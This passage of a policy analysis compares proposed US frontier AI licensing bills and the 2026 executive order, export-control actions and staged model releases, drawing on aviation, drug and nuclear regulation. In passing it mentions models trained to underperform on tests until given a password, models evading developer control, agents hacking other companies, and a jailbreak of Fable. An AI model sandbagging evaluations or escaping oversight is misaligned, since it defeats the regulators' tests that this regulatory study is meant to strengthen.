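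Requiring approval makes the most difference when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Larkmoor's testers disagree about whether its new model gives real help to people who attack power grids. Under the July version of FRONTIER, Larkmoor could release the model the same day. The Secretary would have to justify any order to stop it, and the testers' disagreement would be weak support for a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, Larkmoor would have to wait. It would need to resolve the disagreement, add safeguards or persuade the regulator that the remaining doubt was tolerable.

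A final FRONTIER order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, so the model would return to the market if the department were too busy or distracted to make one. Under MONITOR, the same inattention would keep a model off the market, whether dangerous or harmless.

Outside testing separates the people who gather the evidence from the officials who decide. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a good result, as long as it doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts. The regulator would still need its own experts to judge whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was weak. Without them, it would have to rely on the tester's reputation.

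Hashim and colleagues do not set out the grounds on which the government would approve or refuse a model. Whether a developer's security, governance or finances could decide the outcome depends on how the bill words those grounds. If MONITOR follows S. 5616, a developer with careless security and good test results would get approval, though it might be fined. Under the rules for nuclear reactors, an applicant must meet every condition. A regulator with similar rules for AI could refuse a model that had passed its tests if the company could not protect the weights.

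Under both patterns, a bad enough test result would cause the application to be refused. The patterns differ in whether an application could also be refused on structural criteria. Because MONITOR relies on outside testing, a developer would be unlikely to win approval on structural criteria alone.

Schiff's earlier writing suggests that he is interested in more than test scores. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) praises the idea of placing truly independent monitors within AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and calls for a law requiring this of every company. Monitors inside a company can see whether managers overrule the safety staff and whether engineers follow the security rules. But Schiff wrote the article almost three months before he introduced the bill, so it is evidence of his aims and does not establish what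 the bill requires.

Hashim and colleagues mention no insurance or capital requirement in the three bills they compare, MONITOR, FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act.

### SAFE would put government testers inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, though they reserve the word "licensing" for MONITOR. Unlike the other two, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing. They would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. This would give the government its own evidence about a model before the developer's staff began to rely on it.

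Under SAFE, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed "unacceptably dangerous", the phrase Hashim and colleagues use in their summary. If the statute is as broad as their summary, it would leave more room for judgment than FRONTIER's emergency power, which requires a finding about mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. SAFE's sponsors also want a separate emergency power. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties for violations. The November outline presents the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

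SAFE would also regulate how quickly developers make progress, which none of the earlier licensing proposals tried to do directly. CAISI could require companies to specify and respect limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a stated level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction.

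A regulator would need different evidence to enforce each of these limits. To check how fast capabilities are growing, it would need to test successive models with the same or comparable evaluations, and a developer might be able to make its progress look slower by letting a model underperform. To check a limit on inputs, such as computing power, inspectors could read a data center's records. To check human oversight, they could find out who approved each experiment and whether that person had time to understand it. The input limit and the oversight requirement are structural criteria in a binding federal rule, though they would limit what a developer may build without establishing that a finished model is safe.

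The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an agent that breaks into another company's system while trying to finish a task. The rule resembles the right to sue that Hawley suggested in 2023, and like that right, it would do little for victims if the developer could not pay.

Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed the bill. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately, so in the meantime the government could act against an urgent danger but could not enforce most of the ordinary standards. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. But an agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a model might easily pass a standard written in a few weeks without being safe.

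### Shutdown orders, bans and a company's draft

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, to address the simpler problem of how to stop a system that is already running. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. An inspector could check that the switch works, for example by ordering a drill, without measuring how dangerous the model is. Deciding to use the switch would still require evidence of an emergency, which might come from an incident in progress rather than from a test.

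In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill but had not introduced it. They wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as the July version of FRONTIER would have done in part.

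Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under such a ban, an agency would not have to decide which superintelligent systems are safe enough to release, but it would still have to decide which systems are superintelligent, which depends partly on their capabilities.

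Anthropic, which would be subject to any such law, circulated a draft bill among lawmakers in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the confidential text that Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

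The numbers match those in FRONTIER, but the list of dangers is shorter. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also omits crimes such as extortion that a model commits without human oversight, unless they fall under one of the three headings. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, whereas FRONTIER would require them to obtain a license. They would periodically assess both the company and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

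The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule prevents a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. FRONTIER's sponsors acknowledged this danger when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report annually on whether verification organizations remain independent. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June.

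### Permission, testing and remedies

| Bill or draft | Permission required before release? | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | No, but the developer must take part in the testing program | Department of Energy | Fine developers that deploy outside the program |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | No | Licensed verification organizations, for the largest developers | Suspend or restrict a model for 45 or 90 days over an imminent catastrophic risk |
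| FRONTIER, revised, November 2026 | No | Verification organizations | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR, December 2026 | Yes | Verification organizations | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI, draft, December 2026 | No, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Block a release, halt a model in an emergency, impose civil penalties |
| AI Kill Switch, July 2026 | No | None named | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
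| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | No | None named | Block unsafe models |
| Sanders, September 2026 | Superintelligence banned outright | None named | Police the industry through a new department |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | No | Registered independent evaluators | Block a model over an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

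## How did the United States come to clear model releases without a licensing law?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Anthropic chose its partners itself, as OpenAI did in a similar program called Daybreak. By July, each company had held back or withdrawn a model because of the government, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

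### An order that disclaims licensing

Federal officials were already testing models under agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's CAISI and its predecessor had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

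That month, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security in front of technology executives. The White House canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American developers in their race with China. To Tillipman, the more revealing worry was that a voluntary review could become a license. Twelve days after the cancellation, on June 2, Trump signed a version that gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

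The text of Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a sequence:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
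4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Read literally, the order puts the 30 days before the partners get the model, and it sets no limit on how long the partners' head start may last. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month before public release, although news reports often describe the 30 days as the last month before it.

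The June 2 order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer covers only the one section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The order therefore created no licensing power but left existing ones in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

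### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying system. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a license, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. HSF Kramer adds that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

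Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls, uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular product. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips, but HSF Kramer writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The procedure is quick because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licenses, do not have to sign off on these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS,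 told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick did not explain what Anthropic had done wrong. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

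If those results are right, the jailbreak added nothing to what an attacker could already do, and it would not count as a dangerous capability under the test that Anderljung and colleagues propose. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock. According to the administration, another problem was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

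Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. The four included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced their own bills the next month. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had measured all models against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They understood that the department had relied on a rule about technology that could serve a foreign military's intelligence work, and asked what facts supported using it in this case.

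Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, and to let foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed off the market until he withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming.

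Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to understand, because Kessler, asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, said that CAISI assesses models for the department. CAISI might have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or found them strong but not strong enough. Nobody outside the government can tell, because the department published no finding.

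### A green light for GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

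OpenAI agreed. The next day it began a limited preview, with roughly 20 partners by one account. Reports differ on how much the government controlled the list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that the government first had to clear each customer. OpenAI wrote more mildly in its announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, and said it should not become the long-term default.

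On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI's public launch, which followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he called the process a "collaborative back and forth."

A White House official, however, told CNBC in July that the administration does not approve releases, that companies choose to meet and test with the government, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The same CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites a person familiar with the plans who said that partners in future early releases would need explicit government approval. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle,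 a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. A source said it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could get new models.

### The August framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review, and on August 3 the White House announced that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration did not publish the details, even though the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

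Officials presented the framework to invited companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even the firms that are supposed to follow it have been working partly from memory. What outsiders know comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest description:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
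- During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are close to their final form.

The exemption for open models is awkward because nobody can recall those models once they are released. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Asking for near-final models also has a drawback. Testers examine something close to what customers will use, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. MIRI criticized the same gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

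The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, according to a later Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). The omission stands out because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

The next step in the arrangement was a Joint Commitment on September 29. Two weeks later, the framework had not been published, and Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it. In December, Hashim and colleagues still described the practice as current.

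### How a voluntary scheme can bind

Suppose Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. No statute requires it to tell the government. But if it launches the model without a review, Commerce can send it the kind of letter Anthropic got, and Larkmoor would have to apply for a license or cut off every foreign user that evening. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that any company tempted to ignore the executive order now knows BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

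A planned delay is much easier to manage than a shutdown like Anthropic's, especially if Larkmoor can use the time to finish its own tests. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18 days, less than the full 30-day review, but on June 12 the company could not know when it would end, and its customers had already built the models into their work.

The threat is limited because it depends on the developer having foreign users or staff. A company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, and Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid an order. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable, and federal testers and outside groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, yet the order came three days after launch. A developer could conclude from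 this that cooperating offers little protection. OpenAI seems to have concluded, two weeks later, that it should agree to what officials asked.

Larkmoor might also want to sell to the government, which Tillipman argues gives officials a second source of leverage. She describes how a preference for reviewed models could become a requirement. Congress could write it into purchasing law. The White House could issue guidance that agencies turn into contract clauses, much as a federal program for checking the security of cloud services began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies. Or a single contracting officer could award extra points to a bidder whose model has been through the review. Losing bidders would notice that the winners' models had been reviewed, so no one would have to announce a mandate.

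The pressure can also reach a developer with no federal contracts. If a consulting firm uses Larkmoor's model on an agency contract that requires a reviewed model, the firm will pass the requirement on to Larkmoor or change suppliers. Tillipman was writing in June about what agencies could do, so this part of her argument is a forecast. But developers had already seen how a dispute with the government could harm them. Earlier in the year, after a contract dispute, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and the government ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

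Trusted partners who get early access to a powerful cybersecurity model have weeks to repair their own systems before attackers have anything comparable, and the developer gets revenue and feedback. If officials decide who is on the list of partners, Larkmoor needs their goodwill to serve its best customers, and the customers need it too. The order refers to collaborating on the choice. Lutnick's letter of June 26 went further. Any organization he left off the list needed a license from Commerce to use Mythos, and he could remove a name at any time.

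None of this works on a developer that does not need Washington's approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about being in them. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

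### What a developer has to show

Under the order, the NSA decides whether a model is covered based only on the model's cyber capability, so being able to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify it. The framework's term "national security risks" may be broader. Developers can ask whether a model crosses the threshold, but they see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", and Tillipman points out that the NSA could designate a model without being asked.

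Less is public about how a model is cleared. In both 2026 cases, the developer negotiated with senior officials and made changes. CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards, and it reportedly evaluated GPT-5.6 before its release. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Those promises may have helped, since Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" when he eased the controls. His stated reason on June 26 and June 30 was an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it. He did not publish the evaluation or say what level of risk would have been acceptable.

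Structural criteria hardly appear. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, to protect the developer's model while officials have it. No known rule requires a developer to secure its own weights to a given standard, pass a check on its owners and managers, or carry insurance. The closest requirement is the control over who receives the model, but that concerns customers. As far as outsiders can see, clearance depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, both of which testing can assess.

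There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. Tillipman accepts that developers would quickly train their models to beat a published test, and that attackers could learn from its threat scenarios. She objects that the standard itself and the reasons for a designation are also secret. Cato Institute (2026) lists other things the public will not learn, such as which companies are covered and who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing would stay away because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

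### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Together they give the president control over the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic's models, and the Center doubts that a request made in those circumstances can be called voluntary. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries most that officials could abuse their control, for example by secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refusing the other, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It wants Congress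 to define a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has little in common with the Center politically, but he told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

No statute compels anyone to take part. The order expressly says it does not create a licensing requirement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the design as oversight that stops short of formal licensing. It warns that major developers could decline to participate, leaving gaps. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, though at commercial and political risk. Under a true licensing system, releasing it without approval would have been an offense.

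Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit helps to distinguish the episodes. The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement in the ordinary legal sense, because Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export license under an existing statute and threatened penalties. However, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the statute unprecedented and open to legal question. The clearance of GPT-5.6 had some features of a permit, including official discretion and something very like an affirmative grant, but no statute prohibited the release before it was cleared.

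That missing prohibition matters less to a developer deciding whether to launch than to a lawyer. OpenAI waited for clearance, as it would have under a license. But a licensing statute would also have specified what OpenAI had to prove and how long officials could take to decide. The order gives a developer no right it could enforce in court.

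## What would be licensed: the company, the training run, the model or the data center?

A law requiring AI licenses would have to specify what needs one. A medical license covers a person, a building permit covers a project, and a drug approval covers a product. Congress could license a company, a data center, a training run or the release of a model, and its choice would determine what evidence officials have when they decide whether to grant a license.

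| What needs the license | When officials decide | What they can examine | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Before it starts frontier work, then at renewal | Security, managers, accounts, procedures, past conduct | What its next model will be able to do |
| The data center | Before it runs large jobs | Buildings, access controls, number of chips, checks on customers | What customers will train there |
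| The training run | Before training starts | Planned compute, data and design; forecasts based on earlier models | Whether the forecasts are right |
| The release of a model | After training | Tests of the model and its safeguards | How the public will use and modify it |

A regime can combine several of these. In 2023, Microsoft proposed one license for developers and another for data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals, usage reports from data centers, and a gate before release.

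How long a license stays useful also depends on what is licensed. Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, could train a dozen models under one company license, while a release license would cover a single model and perhaps its minor updates. A longer license saves paperwork, but the evidence it was based on becomes outdated. Larkmoor's careful handling of a mediocre coding assistant, for example, is little evidence of how it would handle a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

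### Permission to train and permission to release

A license to deploy a model is the more familiar kind, since regulators of drugs and many other risky products step in before a sale. Anderljung and colleagues think it may not be enough by itself, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also let employees and hired testers use a model before releasing it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model if it can use the model to create intellectual property and sell that instead.

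Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that a development license could be a useful complement. Because the model does not exist when the developer applies, the conditions would concern the developer's security and its procedures for assessing risk. They worry that such rules could burden research, including safety research, and suggest subsidies for smaller companies. They cite experimental aircraft as a precedent, since these need a special certificate and must obey special restrictions even during test flights.

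*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) explains in detail how one agency could control both stages. The process, based mainly on aircraft certification, applies to any model that will take more than 10^26 operations to train.

1. Before training, the developer applies for an authorization. It describes the model's design, data and intended use, gives a timetable for the compute, and predicts how well the model will perform at set points along the way. It also lists its safety measures and the data centers it will use, which must be secure enough for a model of the predicted ability.
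2. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it has to revise its forecasts, and the agency can demand better security or pause the run. Meanwhile, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing which ones it has picked. If the results satisfy the agency, it issues a document that sets out the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal.
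4. After release, the developer keeps testing the model and reporting incidents, and inspectors keep visiting.

Officials can check the forecasts before there is a model. The developer also has a reason to forecast accurately, since a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary security and one that is too low risks a pause. However, Salvador concedes that the available forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

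Writing down the requirements before the final tests would protect both sides. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no published standard to meet. But Salvador does not list the requirements. He rates both writing a comprehensive list and finding experiments that prove compliance as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them. His scheme begins with forecasts and structural criteria and relies on evaluations from the second step onward.

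### Aviation: a design, a factory and an airline

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models for AI. Each industry has a different way of judging products and organizations.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and all its parts. The requirements can be very specific. Salvador cites a rule that emergency lights must provide the required illumination for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and another that sets a minimum climb gradient for two-engine airliners. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. The manufacturer runs the tests, and the FAA's own pilots fly the aircraft to verify the flight data.

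A manufacturer needs a production certificate to build copies of the approved design, and the FAA examines whether the factory's quality system will catch a plane that differs from that design. An airline needs an air carrier certificate, which depends on its managers, manuals, maintenance and crew training. The Department of Transportation separately checks whether a new airline has competent management, enough money and a disposition to obey the law.

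The type certificate therefore covers the product, while the factory and airline certificates cover organizations. Even an excellent airline may carry passengers only in aircraft of a certified design, and it must train its pilots however good that design is.

For AI, approval of a model would correspond to the type certificate, and a company license to the airline's certificate. The factory certificate is harder to translate, because copies of a weights file are exact and a data center will not produce a defective one. The risks at a data center are theft and what Salvador calls model substitution, in which a developer gets approval for one model and then runs another. Substitution could begin during the tests, because a developer can train a model to perform below its abilities until it receives a password.

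### Drugs: permission in phases

In May 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said an executive order might set out a process for proving future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review, unlike the FDA's mandatory one.

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to try it on people. The FDA has up to 30 days to review the plan. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The company uses the results of each phase to design the next, so that few people take the drug while little is known about it. The company then submits all its evidence, and FDA experts typically take six to ten months to decide. After approval, the agency can order further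 trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

In nearly all of its drug review, the FDA judges the product. It also judges the organization when it inspects factories and trial records, but it does not grant companies a general license to invent drugs.

A staged release of an AI model, such as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, resembles a drug trial, except that the worst harms from AI would often fall on people other than the user. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so a trial in a few hundred patients will reveal the common side effects. Vetted partners do not try to attack a power grid, so a preview limited to them shows little about what criminals could do with the model, and testers have to imitate criminals to find out.

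### Nuclear power: permission to build and to operate

The traditional route to running a reactor has two steps. A company first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. The commission can grant the permit while some technical details remain open. When the plant is nearly finished, the company submits a final analysis, and it needs an operating license before it can start the reactor. Under a newer route, a single license covers both construction and operation, and the commission decides before construction which inspections and tests the finished plant must pass.

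The regulator considers both the product and the organization at each step of reactor licensing. The safety analyses deal with the reactor and its site, while other findings deal with the applicant's technical competence and finances, including coverage for accidents. The people who operate the controls need their own licenses.

This is the closest match for separate licenses to train and release a model, and it shows a danger in splitting them. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an authorized training run will press hard for permission to use the result, and the officials who authorized it may find it awkward to refuse. Agreeing on the tests beforehand, as in the combined nuclear license, makes a refusal easier to defend. But engineers can predict a reactor's behavior from drawings far more reliably than AI developers can predict what a model will be able to do,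 so a permit to train would leave more of the safety question open than a permit to build a reactor.

### When approval regulation works

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA. His paper with Ezell, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Firms test more than they otherwise would because they need approval, and they behave well because they will need it again for later products. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that help this work for drugs, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

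- **An identifiable product.** A molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients. Developers and customers keep modifying AI models and connecting them to other software, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.
- **Identifiable firms.** The companies that train frontier models are well known. The businesses that adapt and deploy those models are harder to keep track of, and they may lack the access or expertise to test them properly.
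- **Tests that measure the risk.** Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its probability. For AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone the probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers who attack a model to find its flaws with the officials who ran stress tests on financial institutions before 2008 and did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.
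- **Visible testing.** Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA. An AI company can run a test on its own computers and never mention the result.
- **Visible development.** A large training run needs so many chips that cloud providers, and through them regulators, may be able to detect it. That becomes harder if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, or train them abroad.
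- **A manageable industry.** The high cost of training keeps the number of frontier developers small. But the FDA also relies on doctors, insurers and courts to control how people use drugs, and AI has few comparable institutions.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Both problems remained in 2026. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcement is fundamentally different from that of earlier controls on technologies with civilian and military uses, because verification is difficult. After the government delayed Fable and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

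Even for drugs, observation is imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

It may be a mistake, though, to wait for good tests before requiring approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) relays an argument by Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies would have a similar reason to study their models if they needed approval to sell them.

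The history of drug law gives this argument some support. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government act only against products already on the market. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a toxic antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs. The FDA had 60 days to object. Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Testing standards improved as the FDA gained power, but this took decades and followed disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe harms from AI could be hard to recover from, which weakens the case for learning by trial and error.

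### The case for regulating the company

Several of these problems come from making the model the object of regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes shifting the focus to the developer. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development, and its duties would cover the company's risky activities as a whole. The paper does not endorse a license, and its approach could support anything from disclosure rules to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

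The case for regulating the company starts with the weakness of compute thresholds. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. It is also unclear whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, or a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted. A company's spending changes more slowly than its methods, and officials can track it without deep technical knowledge.

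A company-wide rule also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Larkmoor could regularly report any major new abilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or running, whatever it called those systems. If the law instead covered only developers whose systems had dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

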